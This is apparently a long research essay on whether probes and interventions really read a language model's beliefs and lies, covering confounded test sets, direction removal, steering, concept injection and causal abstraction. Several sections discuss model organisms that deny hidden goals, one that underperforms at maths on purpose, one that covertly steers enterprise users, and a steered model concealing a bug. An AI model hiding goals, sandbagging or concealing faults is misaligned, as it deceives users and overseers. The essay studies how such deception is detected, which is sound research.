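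In the basic test, the true answers follow the assistant prompt and the false ones follow a persona prompt, so a probe could succeed by detecting the prompt. The researchers therefore also placed both answers after the same persona prompt. Another test separates truth from obedience. For example, the model is told to give 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe must rank "(13)", which is correct but disobeys the instruction, above "[11]". The table gives AUROCs for some of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B.

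| What the probe learned from | Different prompts | Same persona prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Characters with a reason to lie or be honest | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| "Did you lie?" (DYL) | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false answers to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
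| Statements plus instructions to answer wrongly (new probe) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

Every earlier probe except one tended to rank the obedient wrong answer above the correct one. The exception, which is not in the table, scored 0.196 on the basic persona test.

The DYL probe's score of 0.328 has more than one possible explanation. The probe relies on asking the model whether it lied. If a model is playing a flat-earther and researchers insert "The Earth is round" as its answer, the model may treat that sentence as the lie. Someone who defines belief as commitment within the context could say the probe read the state correctly. Von Klinski and colleagues count this as an error because they chose the default assistant's beliefs as the standard. But the probe does not always follow a persona's beliefs. In another test, the prompt described a persona who privately held a false belief, and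 the probe still ranked true answers higher, with an AUROC of 0.993.

The new probe's perfect score on the test of truth against obedience is weak evidence, because its training data included correct answers that broke an instruction. Its results on personas are better evidence because it never saw a persona in training. It succeeded in both versions of the persona test, including the one where the prompts differ. In that version, the true and false answers each obey their own prompt, so detecting disobedience would not have helped.

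The test can't separate truth from default belief, because the researchers discarded every question the assistant got wrong, and the two have the same labels on every remaining example. Probes fitted to simple facts mostly tracked the facts in both role-play studies, but both studies used the same collection of true and false statements, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. There are probably other confounders. On Gemma 4, the DYL probe did almost perfectly on all three tests for known confounders but scored 0.171 when the answers shared a persona prompt.

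### Beliefs elicited in a neutral conversation

Researchers can also label lies by asking a model the same question with and without pressure. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) found this difficult in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*. They treated an answer as a possible lie if it contradicted the model's neutral answer. When they had GPT-5 review the cases with full information, about 25% of the labels changed. Some answers had changed by chance, and others may have changed because the assigned role altered the model's beliefs.

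Their detectors were whole models rather than probes, fine-tuned to report whether they had lied. The detectors' AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on kinds of lies included in training but stayed between 0.70 and 0.75 on new kinds. The researchers suspect the detectors learned the surface features of each setting.

The most favourable results for probes come from Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*. They trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts in which the text itself shows whether a statement is false, for example when an assistant misreports a tool's output. They then tested the probes on falsehoods that depend on what the particular model believes, so the test labels came from a different source than the training labels.

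In one test, the researchers kept a multiple-choice question only if the model chose the same letter in all ten neutral attempts, then gave the model a hint designed to make it switch. They collected cases where it switched and cases where it didn't, and asked, "Would you have given the same answer without the answer key?" The probe compared the activations for "Yes" and "No". Their most flexible probe was nearly perfect on Qwen models with at least 9 billion parameters.

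Ten identical answers are much better evidence than one, though a model that chooses a letter 90% of the time will still pass this filter 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). An answer key is also evidence, so a model that switches its answer after seeing one may sincerely believe the new answer. The follow-up question deals with this difficulty, because the model's claim that it would have given the same answer without the key would still be false.

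But if the hint always points away from the model's neutral answer, switching answers coincides with following the hint. A probe could then succeed by comparing the answer with the hint, without reading any earlier belief. Adding hints that agree with the neutral answer would help to distinguish switching from following the hint. On the larger models, the probe also did no better than a simple baseline, the probability that the model gave to "Yes" and "No". Agreement between these two methods adds little evidence, because the network computes those probabilities from the same activations that the probe reads.

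In another test, models developed in China answered 90 politically sensitive questions. Every probe scored at least 0.98 on all the models except the smallest. Claude Haiku 4.5 supplied the labels by judging whether each answer was false. The researchers did not elicit the models' beliefs separately, and they left out answers that Haiku found neither clearly true nor clearly false. A probe that detected the style of official statements might also have scored well.

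Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested probes on seven of the organisms that Cooney and colleagues had built and one of their own. They compared each organism's denials of its real hidden goal with its denials of goals it didn't have. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight organisms, and 0.81 and 0.83 for the two gender organisms. Cooney and colleagues' results therefore do not set a limit on what probes can do. The new probes had far more training data and could combine several layers and tokens. The test was also easier in one respect, because it included only lies that a chain-of-thought monitor had flagged and honest denials that it had not.

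The researchers' own organism steers users towards a fictional company, but only when the system prompt marks them as enterprise customers. The probe flagged 94% of the organism's denials to enterprise customers and 2% of its denials to free users, with a false-alarm rate of 2% for each group. A probe that only recognised the wording of a denial would not have shown this difference. The researchers suggest that the persona for free users "believes" it has no hidden goal, though one could also say that its denials are true in those conversations.

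The organism that does badly at maths on purpose was the exception, with an AUROC of 0.63. The monitor had classified its chain of thought as lying, and Cooney and colleagues had found that on almost every new maths question it reasoned about underperforming. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the probe is right and that the model may not believe it has the goal when it denies having it. They support this with activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations. However, an oracle may share errors with a probe that reads the same network.

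The AUROC rose to 0.93 after they added an example of the model's underperformance to the conversation. This shows that the probe can work on this organism. But the conversation then contains evidence that the model's denial is false, and the probe learned to detect that kind of falsehood. So the result doesn't show what the model believed without the example. The model's chain of thought may have been a habit left over from training, or the probe may have missed a real belief.

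## Testing whether the model uses what the probe reads

A probe can agree with independent evidence about a model's beliefs even if the model never uses the activations the probe reads. Suppose a model computes that a claim is false, and this leaves a trace at layer 20 that no later layer uses. The output of a probe fitted to the trace would vary with the model's behaviour, because the same computation produced the trace and the behaviour, but changing the trace would not change the behaviour. To find out whether the model uses the trace, a researcher has to change it and check whether the model's output changes.

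### Why networks carry information they do not use

Whatever a layer adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it. Training penalises wrong predictions but does not directly penalise leftover information, so a network can carry a lot of information that does not affect its answers.

In 2021, Abhilasha Ravichander, Yonatan Belinkov and Eduard Hovy trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using data in which properties such as tense could not help with the answer. Probes could still decode those properties. Much of the information came from the pretrained word embeddings the networks started with, rather than from training on the task. In artificial tasks, the networks also encoded properties that the researchers had added to the data as random noise, and probes detected them well above chance.

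### Removing one direction

The simplest test of use is to delete the probe's direction. Let w be the probe's weights divided by their length, so that w is a unit vector (its squared numbers add up to 1). Then w·h is how far the activation extends along w, and subtracting that much of w gives

h′ = h − (w·h)w

Nothing remains along w, because w·h′ = w·h − (w·h)(w·w) = 0.

The two-number truth probe described earlier had weights (2, −1) and b = −0.5. Dividing the weights by their length, 2.24, gives w = (0.89, −0.45). For "Ice is frozen water", h is (1.5, 0.5) and w·h is 1.12. Multiplying w by 1.12 gives (1.0, −0.5), and subtracting this from h leaves (0.5, 1.0). The table shows the same calculation for all six sentences.

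| Sentence | Label | h | w·h | h′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice is frozen water | true | (1.5, 0.5) | 1.12 | (0.5, 1.0) |
| Madrid is in Spain | true | (1.0, 0.5) | 0.67 | (0.4, 0.8) |
| Seven is larger than four | true | (0.5, 1.0) | 0.00 | (0.5, 1.0) |
| Oslo is in Peru | false | (1.0, 1.0) | 0.45 | (0.6, 1.2) |
| Iron is a gas | false | (0.0, 0.5) | −0.22 | (0.2, 0.4) |
| Two is larger than nine | false | (0.0, 1.5) | −0.67 | (0.6, 1.2) |

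The probe now outputs 0.38 for every sentence, since only b is left, and its AUROC is 0.5. This output is not neutral, because with a cut-off at 0.5 the probe classifies all six sentences as false. If the researcher had replaced w·h with its average over the six sentences (0.22) instead of 0, the probe would have output 0.5 for each. Researchers who remove a direction therefore have to decide what it means for the network to have no value for the property.

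The researcher then passes h′ to the next layer, lets the network finish and compares the output with a normal run's. If the output is the same, the network may not use the direction, or it may use information about truth that survived the removal. In the table, true and false sentences have the same average h′, so a new logistic regression would not find a direction that separates them. But the first number in h′ is 0.4 or 0.5 for every true sentence and 0.2 or 0.6 for every false one, so a later layer that responds to values in the middle of this range could still separate all six. This pattern is an accident in a set of six sentences, but the MLPs in real networks can pick out such patterns.

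### Repeated removal and amnesic probing

In real activations, a second linear probe fitted to h′ often works too, because information about a property tends to be spread over several directions. A common remedy is iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020. The researcher fits a probe, removes its direction, fits another probe to what is left and removes that direction as well, until a new probe does no better than chance. If the k directions are unit vectors at right angles to each other, the result is

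h′ = h − (w₁·h)w₁ − … − (wₖ·h)wₖ

Yanai Elazar and colleagues used this procedure in 2021 for what they called amnesic probing. They removed properties such as part of speech from BERT and tested how well it could still predict words. For comparison, they removed the same number of random directions. How accurately a probe decoded a property did not predict how much its removal harmed BERT's predictions, so probe scores would have been a poor guide to which properties BERT relied on.

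The comparison with random directions is useful but lenient. In a space with 4,000 dimensions, a random direction carries on average 1/4,000 of the activations' variance. If the truth direction carries 2%, removing it deletes 80 times as much variance, which alone might do more harm. A stricter comparison would remove a direction that carries just as much variance but predicts an unrelated property.

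### Steering and reversing a value

Instead of deleting a direction, a researcher can push the activation along it. Steering adds a multiple of a chosen direction v:

h′ = h + αv

If v is the unit truth direction and α is 1, the toy probe's total rises by 2.24 for every sentence. For "Iron is a gas", the total rises from −1.0 to 1.24 and p rises from 0.27 to 0.78.

The researcher can also give the property the opposite value by moving the activation across the probe's boundary to the same distance on the other side. The activation for "Iron is a gas" moves from (0.0, 0.5) to (0.8, 0.1), its total changes from −1.0 to 1.0, and p rises from 0.27 to 0.73. Researchers call this a counterfactual intervention because it puts the activation where it might have been if the sentence had been true.

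Moving the activation along the probe's own weights changes p whether or not the network uses that direction, so the evidence of use comes from the network's answers. Steering with Jayabahu's direction for the secret bit, for instance, corrected almost none of the false answers.

### Pearl's ladder

The computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder ranks causal questions by the evidence they require. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) apply this ladder to interpretability in *Position*. Evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on a higher one. Their main example is refusal, where a model declines a harmful request.

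| Rung | Question | What an answer supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do activations at this layer predict refusal? | Refusal is decodable here | Whether the layer represents or computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | The change affects refusal on the prompts tested | Whether this is the mechanism of refusal, and whether it works on new kinds of prompt |
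| Counterfactual | On this prompt, where the model complied, what change would have made it refuse? | The change would have produced refusal in this run | Whether the same change works for other prompts |

A probe's held-out score, however high, is on the lowest rung, while removal and steering are on the second. If adding a direction makes a model refuse, the direction is sufficient to produce refusal under those conditions. Joshi and colleagues call such a direction a control handle. It might combine several concepts, other directions might also work, and ordinary refusals might not depend on it.

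The model needed the direction if it would have answered differently on this prompt without it. Joshi and colleagues place such claims on the top rung and think they are hard to verify, because the researcher has to specify what stays fixed when the direction changes. One part is easier with a network than in medicine, since nobody can both give a patient a drug and withhold it on the same occasion, but a researcher can run the same prompt with and without the direction. It is still hard to know whether subtracting (w·h)w leaves the network the same in every respect except that it no longer represents the sentence as true or false.

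Researchers often describe their results in language that implies a stronger kind of evidence than they have. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that roughly half could be read as claiming more than the methods established. Verbs such as "encodes" were a common cause. This was a pilot study, and some of the apparent overclaiming may be a matter of convention, since researchers who write "encodes" do not always mean that the network uses the information.

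### How completely and how selectively an intervention works

An intervention on truth should change all the network's information about truth and nothing else. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, turned these two aims into scores. Completeness measures how thoroughly the intervention changed the target property. Selectivity measures how little it changed other properties. (This is not the selectivity that Hewitt and Liang measured with control tasks.)

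Canby and colleagues tested BERT on sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door", where it should prefer "locks" to "lock". The sentences came from a collection of more than a million taken from Wikipedia. The target property was the grammatical number of the subject, "boy", and the other property was the number of the noun nearest the verb, "keys". Canby and colleagues fitted one set of probes to guide the interventions. They fitted a second set, the validation probes, on different sentences, chosen so that the numbers of the two nouns were unrelated.

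Suppose an intervention is meant to change the subject from singular to plural, and afterwards the validation probe gives "plural" a probability of 0.9. Completeness is 1 minus the distance between this result and the intended one, which here is

1 − |1 − 0.9| = 0.9

Suppose also that the validation probe for "keys" gave "plural" a probability of 0.9 before the intervention and 0.6 after it. The probability moved by 0.3, and the furthest it could have moved is 0.9, so selectivity is

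1 − 0.3/0.9 = 0.67

The overall score, which the researchers call reliability, is the harmonic mean of the two:

2 × 0.9 × 0.67 / (0.9 + 0.67) = 0.77

The harmonic mean is low whenever either number is low. An intervention that did nothing would have a selectivity of 1 but a completeness near 0, so its reliability would be near 0.

Canby and colleagues compared six methods, including INLP, and none was reliable at every layer. Interventions based on linear probes worked better in later layers, while nonlinear ones worked better in early and middle layers. Methods that removed a property were much less reliable at every layer than methods that gave it the opposite value. More reliable interventions also changed BERT's predictions more, which would be surprising if accidental damage were the main cause of the changes.

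The comparison weakens one conclusion that critics had drawn from earlier failures. Those studies tested removal by checking whether someone could retrain the network to use the property again. Canby and colleagues point out that what matters is whether the existing network uses the property without retraining. They conclude that the worst problems arise from removal and should not count against counterfactual interventions. But they tested only one small network on one grammatical task. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) has since reported perfect completeness for a new method on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

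Both papers measure completeness with another probe. Canby and colleagues interpret the validation probe's output as the degree to which the activation encodes a belief that the sentence has the property. If the intervention and validation probes both read a rival property, an intervention can score as complete without changing the intended property. That could not easily happen with a noun's number, because the researchers had separated out the most likely rival. For truth or deception, the reliability of the completeness score depends on the labels used to train the validation probe.

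### Backup pathways and collateral damage

An intervention can miss a property that the network uses. Suppose a network has two places, A and B, where it stores whether a sentence is true. Its answer normally depends on A, but later layers read B if A carries no signal. A researcher measures how often the network answers correctly when asked whether sentences are true.

| What the researcher removes | Correct answers |
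|---|---|
| Nothing | 90% |
| A | 88% |
| B | 90% |
| A and B | 50% |

A researcher who removed only A would see a drop of 2 points and might conclude that the network hardly uses A, although the answer depends on A in normal runs. Joshi and colleagues cite earlier work in which other pathways through a language model could produce the same behaviour. Testing A and B together exposes the backup, but the researcher has to know about B or search for it. Fitting a probe to a later layer after removing A can help, because if the probe still decodes truth, the information is reaching that layer by another route.

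An intervention can also change the output although the network does not use the property. Suppose the network relies on how formal a sentence is, and the direction u for formality has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the truth direction w. Take an activation that extends a distance s along u, so h = su. Removing w gives

h′ = s(u − 0.6w)

u·h′ = s(1 − 0.6 × 0.6) = 0.64s

The formality signal falls by 36%. If the model's answers change as a result, the researcher may conclude that it uses truth.

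Trying to avoid one error can make the other more likely. Removing more directions is more likely to remove a backup, but each further direction may also carry something else the network needs. In the two-number example, removing a second direction at right angles to the first would leave (0, 0) for every sentence. Neither a probe nor the network could then recover truth or anything else from those numbers. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) makes the same point about nonlinear interventions, which are more powerful but may also do more damage.

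The way the output changes can help distinguish use from damage. If BERT stops distinguishing "lock" from "locks" but predicts other words as accurately as before, it probably used the information about number. If its predictions get worse in general, damage is the better explanation. This check is harder to apply to information about truth, because many different answers could depend on it.

### Removing truth from a scholar of 1500

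*Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them* (Ghosh, November 2026), a preliminary post on the forum LessWrong, applied removal to role-play. Ghosh asked models from four families (Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo) to play a European scholar living in 1500. In that role, the models affirmed 41% to 89% of falsehoods that people believed at the time, compared with 3% to 6% without the role. The truth probes' readings for these falsehoods also moved closer to "true".

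Ghosh tested whether the role changed the model's answers by changing what it treats as true, as these results alone might suggest. Removing the truth directions reduced the role's effect by only 0% to 13%. For example, if the role raised the share of falsehoods the model affirmed from 5% to 65%, a 13% reduction in that effect would leave the share at about 57%.

Another probe was placed where the model was producing its answer. Its outputs correlated with the answers at 0.82 to 0.94, but it accounted for only 1% to 18% of the effect. The simplest explanation is that the role affects the probe's reading and the answer by separate routes. If so, the directions would fail the requirement that a belief-like state helps to produce what the model says, at least for these answers.

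Ghosh is fairly confident about the effect but less certain about the mechanism, and tested only linear probes. Information about truth may remain elsewhere in the activations. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that different kinds of truth have partly overlapping directions, some general and some specific to one domain. If a scholar's answers about medicine depend on a direction specific to medicine, removing a general direction could leave most of the effect in place.

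The role may also change the directions that encode truth. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* found that models encode the same trait, such as assertiveness, differently under different personas. If this holds for truth too, the directions found under the ordinary assistant persona may not be the ones the model uses when it plays the scholar. The probes' shift shows that the old directions still pick up something during the role-play, but they may miss other relevant information. A null result would be more convincing if researchers fitted new truth probes to the scholar's own activations, removed those directions as well, and checked that no later probe could decode truth.

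The shift also needs explaining, because *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* found that prompts alone barely moved its truth probe. The two projects used different characters, statements and probes, any of which could account for the difference.

### When steering produces its own confirmation

Researchers also use steering to create a known internal state and check a model's reports against it. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic introduced this method, concept injection, in late 2025. The current version of the paper, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), notes that conversation alone can't distinguish genuine introspection from confabulation, in which a model invents a plausible report. Lindsey therefore added the direction for a known concept to a model's activations and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought and, if so, what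 the thought was about. Some models sometimes noticed and named the concept. Rivera (2025), in *Training Introspective Behavior*, puts the best model's success rate at about 20%.

A model that correctly names an added concept may not have read its own state, because adding the direction for "bread" also makes the model more likely to write "bread", whatever the question is. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) tested this explanation in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, using 821 concepts and two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They computed each concept's direction by subtracting the activations for neutral prompts from those for prompts about the concept.

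| | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Reported an injection, range across layers | 3.6–53.9% | 4.3–31.7% |
| Named the right concept, range across layers | 1.3–13.9% | 0.7–12.9% |
| Reported an injection when there was none | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |
| Wrong names that were "apple" | 74.8% | 21.3% |

The models reported an injection much more often than they correctly named the injected concept. If they had partly detected the concept, their wrong guesses should have resembled it, such as "toast" for "bread". Instead they tended to guess common, concrete words, most often "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something unusual has happened but not what it is, and that the steering itself produces the correct names.

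Two further experiments support this. In the first, the researchers made the model say the concept word before the question, and correct naming increased more than detection did. The largest gains for Qwen were 17.7 points for naming and 11.4 for detection. In the second, they steered Qwen while it processed the question but stopped before it answered. Correct naming fell sharply, as one would expect if the steering had been supplying the word while the model wrote its answer.

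Their evidence for detection is less clear. Thirty trials without a false alarm are compatible with a false-alarm rate of nearly 10%. The researchers counted only coherent responses, which became rarer with stronger steering. At many layers, steered models were just as likely to say that a different model had received an injection as to say that they had. Even at a layer chosen because it had little of this problem, Qwen said in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. These rates were lower than the rate for the real question, so some evidence of detection remains after allowing for a general tendency to say yes.

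There is no obvious reason why steering a model towards "bread" would make it talk about injections, so its report of an injection is better evidence of introspection than its use of the word "bread". *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) also found that separate circuits in different layers handle detecting an injection and naming it. But Shiller (2026), in *LLM Introspection*, reviewed a year of such experiments, repeated them on many models and called the results "fairly messy". Shiller thinks other factors can explain much of what looks like introspection, though outsiders can't fully test the companies' strongest models.

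The same problem arises when researchers steer with a probe's direction. If they add a "deception" direction and the model starts writing about lies, they have learned only that the direction affects the topic. They would learn more from an effect that a change of topic doesn't explain. Suppose a model has found a bug in its own code and the user asks whether the code works. If adding the direction makes the model conceal the bug, without mentioning deception, and subtracting it makes the model report the bug, the researchers have some evidence that the direction influences deceptive behaviour. The evidence would be stronger if adding or subtracting the direction had no effect when the code had no bug.

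### What positive and negative results support

How far a result should change someone's mind depends on how often each kind of error occurs. In an invented example, a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that a model uses a direction. If it does, a backup pathway hides the effect of removal 40% of the time. If it does not, damage to other information changes the output anyway 20% of the time. After a positive result, meaning a change in the output, the probability of use is

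0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 75%

After a negative result it is

0.4 / (0.4 + 0.8) = 33%

The table shows what happens if the researcher improves the test in one respect at a time.

| Test | Probability of use after a positive result | Probability of use after a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 75% | 33% |
| Less damage (5% instead of 20%) | 92% | 30% |
| Fewer hidden effects (10% instead of 40%) | 82% | 11% |

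Controls for damage, such as removing an unrelated direction with the same variance, mainly strengthen the evidence when removing the probe's direction changes the model's behavior. If the behavior doesn't change, the model may still be using the same information from elsewhere in its activations, so the researcher needs to find and remove that too. Ghosh's negative result would therefore benefit most from a search for other information about truth in the activations. Nobody knows how often these tests give false positives or false negatives for truth or deception, but a researcher can estimate both rates by running the same test on a network built to use a known direction and on one built to ignore it.

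A positive result with good controls is evidence that the model's output depends on the direction on the prompts tested. A negative result is evidence that removing this direction at this layer makes little difference, but it does not show that the model ignores the property. Even a positive result does not establish what the direction represents. For example, Jayabahu's ally probe was trained on truth labels but followed the prescribed answer in rival rounds. If removing its direction had changed the model's answers, the model would have been using the direction, but "truth" would still have been the wrong name for it.

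## Testing whether what the model uses is the named concept

To choose between two names for a direction that a model uses, such as "truth" and "the prescribed answer", a researcher needs an intervention whose expected effect depends on which name is correct.

### Interchange interventions

To test a theory with interchange interventions, a researcher first writes it as a causal model, which lists the variables the network is supposed to compute and how they depend on one another. An interchange intervention then replaces some of the network's activations on one input with the corresponding activations from another input. If the replacement always has the same effect as swapping the matching variable in the causal model, the causal model is a correct simplified description of the network. Atticus Geiger and colleagues, who developed the approach, call this relation causal abstraction.

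Suppose a network adds three numbers, x, y and z, and the theory is that it adds the first two before it adds the third:

S = x + y

output = S + z

The researcher guesses that certain activations at layer 10 hold S, the sum of the first two numbers. The base run is 1 + 2 + 3, the source run is 4 + 5 + 1, and their normal outputs are 6 and 10. The researcher repeats the base run but replaces those activations with the ones from the source run. In the causal model, S changes from 3 to 9 while the third number, z, stays at 3, so the output should be 12. Other theories about what the activations hold predict other outputs.

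| What the activations hold | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| x + y | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| x | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |
| y | 1 + 5 + 3 = 9 |
| y + z | 1 + 6 = 7 |
| The final answer | 10 |
| Nothing the network uses | 6 |

An output of 12 counts against every row but the first. An output of 9 would leave two possibilities, and the researcher would need a different source to separate x from y. Joshi and colleagues use the term "equivalence class" for hypotheses that the available evidence can't separate. They compare such hypotheses to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, that look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet.

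The researcher repeats the swap with many pairs of runs. The share of outputs that match the prediction is the interchange intervention accuracy, so 84 matches in 100 swaps give 0.84. Some matches are weak evidence for the theory because it predicts that the swap won't change the output. For example, if the base is 1 + 2 + 3 and the source is 2 + 1 + 5, both first sums are 3, so the theory predicts an output of 6, which the network would also give if it ignored the swapped activations. With digits from 0 to 9 chosen at random, the first sums are equal in 6.7% of pairs. If they were equal in 20 of the 100 swaps and all 20 matched, the theory passed 64 of the 80 swaps that could have counted against it, or 0.80. The problem is worse for a network that only answers yes or no, because a wrong theory can match half the outputs by chance.

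The 16 failures may also follow a pattern. If they all involve a first sum of 10 or more, the network may treat large sums differently, and the theory would hold only for small ones.

The same test could determine what a direction represents in Jayabahu's game. In the base round, the user is a rival and the secret bit is 1, so the model reports 0. The experimenter then inserts the activations from an ally round.

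| Secret bit in the ally round | Report if the activations hold the secret bit | Report if they hold the prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

When answering a rival, the model still has to reverse the bit if the activations hold the secret bit, but not if they hold the prescribed answer. The two theories therefore make different predictions in both rows. They would have made the same predictions in both if the base had been another ally round, so interventions, like labels, can fail to distinguish between theories.

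All this assumes that the researcher knows which activations to swap. A network rarely keeps a variable in a few separate numbers, so researchers often swap only the part of the activation that lies along some direction v. If v is a unit vector, the new activation is

h′ = h_base + (v·h_source − v·h_base)v

In distributed alignment search, Geiger and colleagues train v, or several such directions, so that the swaps produce the outputs the causal model predicts. In 2023 Zhengxuan Wu, Geiger and colleagues applied a version of this method to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter language model, asking it whether a price lay between two limits. They found directions that matched a causal model with two yes-or-no variables, one for whether the price was above the lower limit and one for whether it was below the upper limit.

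### How researchers corrected the theory of Othello-GPT

Othello-GPT is the best example of an intervention that succeeded even though the theory behind it was slightly wrong. The network learned to predict legal Othello moves almost perfectly, although Li and colleagues never gave it a board or the rules. Their linear probes for colour did poorly and their probes with a hidden layer did well, so they concluded that the network represents the board nonlinearly.

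They then adjusted the activations until the nonlinear probe classified a chosen disc as the other colour, and let the network continue. A move in Othello is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. If a row contains an empty square, then an opponent's disc, then one of the player's, the player can legally move to the empty square. If the edit changes the middle disc to the player's colour, that row no longer makes the move legal, and the network should stop predicting it unless another line does. The predictions mostly changed in this way, even for boards that no sequence of legal moves could produce.

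In early 2023 Neel Nanda revisited the linear probes that had performed poorly. He fitted one set to positions with Black to move and another to positions with White to move. The direction that marked a black disc in the first set tended to mark a white disc in the second, which makes sense if the network records whether each disc belongs to the player about to move. This pattern led to the labels "mine" and "theirs", and linear probes trained on those labels succeeded. When Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg added or subtracted the direction for one square, the predicted moves changed as if the disc on that square had changed owner.

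Li and colleagues' interventions worked because the player to move is fixed in any one position. Turning a black disc white is then the same change as turning "mine" into "theirs" or the reverse, so a successful edit supports both descriptions equally. The two descriptions lead to different predictions when a researcher uses one direction on both players' turns. A direction taken from Black's turns marks a disc as both black and "mine". Adding it on White's turn should make the disc black if the network stores colour, but white if it stores ownership.

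Nanda and colleagues changed the labels after a probe had failed, but this differs from dropping the sentences a probe got wrong. A rule fixes every new label from the moves alone, so the labels could not be chosen disc by disc to suit the probe. The new description also yielded falsifiable predictions about interventions, and it explained why the old linear probes failed and the nonlinear ones succeeded.

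A truth probe could score poorly for a similar reason. Suppose a network stores whether the current speaker would accept a statement and, separately, whether that speaker is reliable. Linear probes for truth would fail on a mixture of reliable speakers and speakers who are usually wrong, even though the network has all the information needed to work out what is true.

### When a swap creates the effect

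A swap can also produce the predicted output through a route the network doesn't normally use. In an invented example, an activation has two numbers. The first is 1 when the subject of a sentence is plural and −1 when it is singular, but no later layer uses it. The second would make the network write "are" instead of "is" if it rose to 1, but in ordinary sentences it is always 0. The network gets the information about whether the subject is plural from somewhere else.

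A researcher swaps along v = (0.71, 0.71), from a plural source (1, 0) to a singular base (−1, 0). The values of v·h are 0.71 and −0.71, so the swap adds 1.41 times v, which is (1, 1):

h′ = (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The network now outputs "are", as it should if v held the subject's grammatical number. But swapping the first number alone has no effect because nothing later in the network uses it, and swapping the second alone has no effect because it is 0 in both runs. Swapping along the diagonal direction lets a difference in the first number, which carries the information, change the second, which affects the output.

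Makelov and colleagues described this problem in 2023 as an interpretability illusion and reported examples in the language model GPT-2 Small. The risk is greatest when a search chooses v because it produces the desired output, as distributed alignment search does. Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that the definition of an illusion is too broad, since it also covers explanations that most people would accept as good. They attributed the examples to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions.

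The reply weakens the claim that such illusions are common, but it doesn't rule them out. Two checks help whichever definition one prefers. The researcher can remove from v the part that later layers can't read, then repeat the swap. In the invented example, this leaves only the second number, and the effect disappears. The researcher can also check whether the new activation resembles any that occur in ordinary runs. In the example, the new activation is (0, 1), which never occurs in ordinary runs.

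The essay *Your Causal Variables Are Irreducibly Subjective* recounts a similar reversal in research on where models store facts. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues traced factual knowledge to particular layers. A year later Peter Hase and colleagues found that this tracing did not predict which layers were best to edit. In 2025 Zihao Wang and Victor Veitch found that optimised edits at random locations could work just as well. Changing a fact by editing one location is therefore weak evidence that the model stored the fact there.

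### Mappings that can fit any theory

The swap also depends on the mapping between the theory's variables and the model's activations. The definition of causal abstraction does not require this mapping to be linear, and a sufficiently flexible mapping can make a false theory pass the test.

If every addition problem produces a different activation in the network that adds three numbers, a flexible mapping can act as a lookup table. Whenever the theory requires a new value of S, the mapping supplies the activation from a complete problem that already has the right answer.

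| Theory | Predicted output | Sum whose activation the mapping supplies |
|---|---|---|
| The network adds x and y first | 12 | 4 + 5 + 3 |
| The network adds y and z first | 7 | 1 + 5 + 1 |

Both theories get perfect scores on the same network, although they describe different calculations and the network may do neither. Denis Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that, under fairly mild assumptions, an unrestricted mapping can match any network to any algorithm. They also matched a randomly initialised language model to an algorithm with 100% accuracy, even though the model could not do the task. Newman's objection applies here too, because we learn very little from the claim that some correspondence exists if anything counts as one.

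Researchers usually respond by allowing only linear mappings. *Your Causal Variables Are Irreducibly Subjective* calls this restriction a modelling choice that only human judgement about examples can validate. But researchers can partly test that choice by using the same kind of mapping on an untrained network, or with a theory they know to be wrong. If linear swaps score 0.84 for "x and y first" and 0.15 for "y and z first", the freedom of the mapping can't explain the whole difference. The restriction can also mislead researchers. With the labels "black" and "white", it would have led them to reject the idea that Othello-GPT keeps track of the board.

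### Stating assumptions and choosing variables

Zezheng Lin and Fengming Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, want researchers to state the assumptions under which their evidence would establish the cause they name. For activation swaps, these include that the chosen components contain every relevant pathway and that the swap doesn't activate a dormant one. For causal abstraction, they include that the search found a real correspondence rather than an artefact. Lin and Liu also want each paper to test at least one of its assumptions and explain how its conclusions would change if the assumptions were false.

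Their slogan is "Validation is not identification." In the addition example, the 0.84 accuracy is validation. The claim that the network computes x + y also requires that the swap left z alone and did not supply an answer by another route. A researcher can test whether the swap left z alone by changing z afterward and checking whether the output changes by the same amount.

Lin and Liu looked for such statements in ten papers. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed some of them. They then report finding no such section in 30 papers, but the coders read only the titles, abstracts and publication details, which were unlikely to show whether the main text had one. The two coders also agreed only 57% of the time on how fully each paper disclosed its assumptions. The audit is therefore weak evidence about how common the omission is. The argument for disclosure doesn't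 depend on the audit, since the invented "are" example would mislead anyone who ignored the dormant route.

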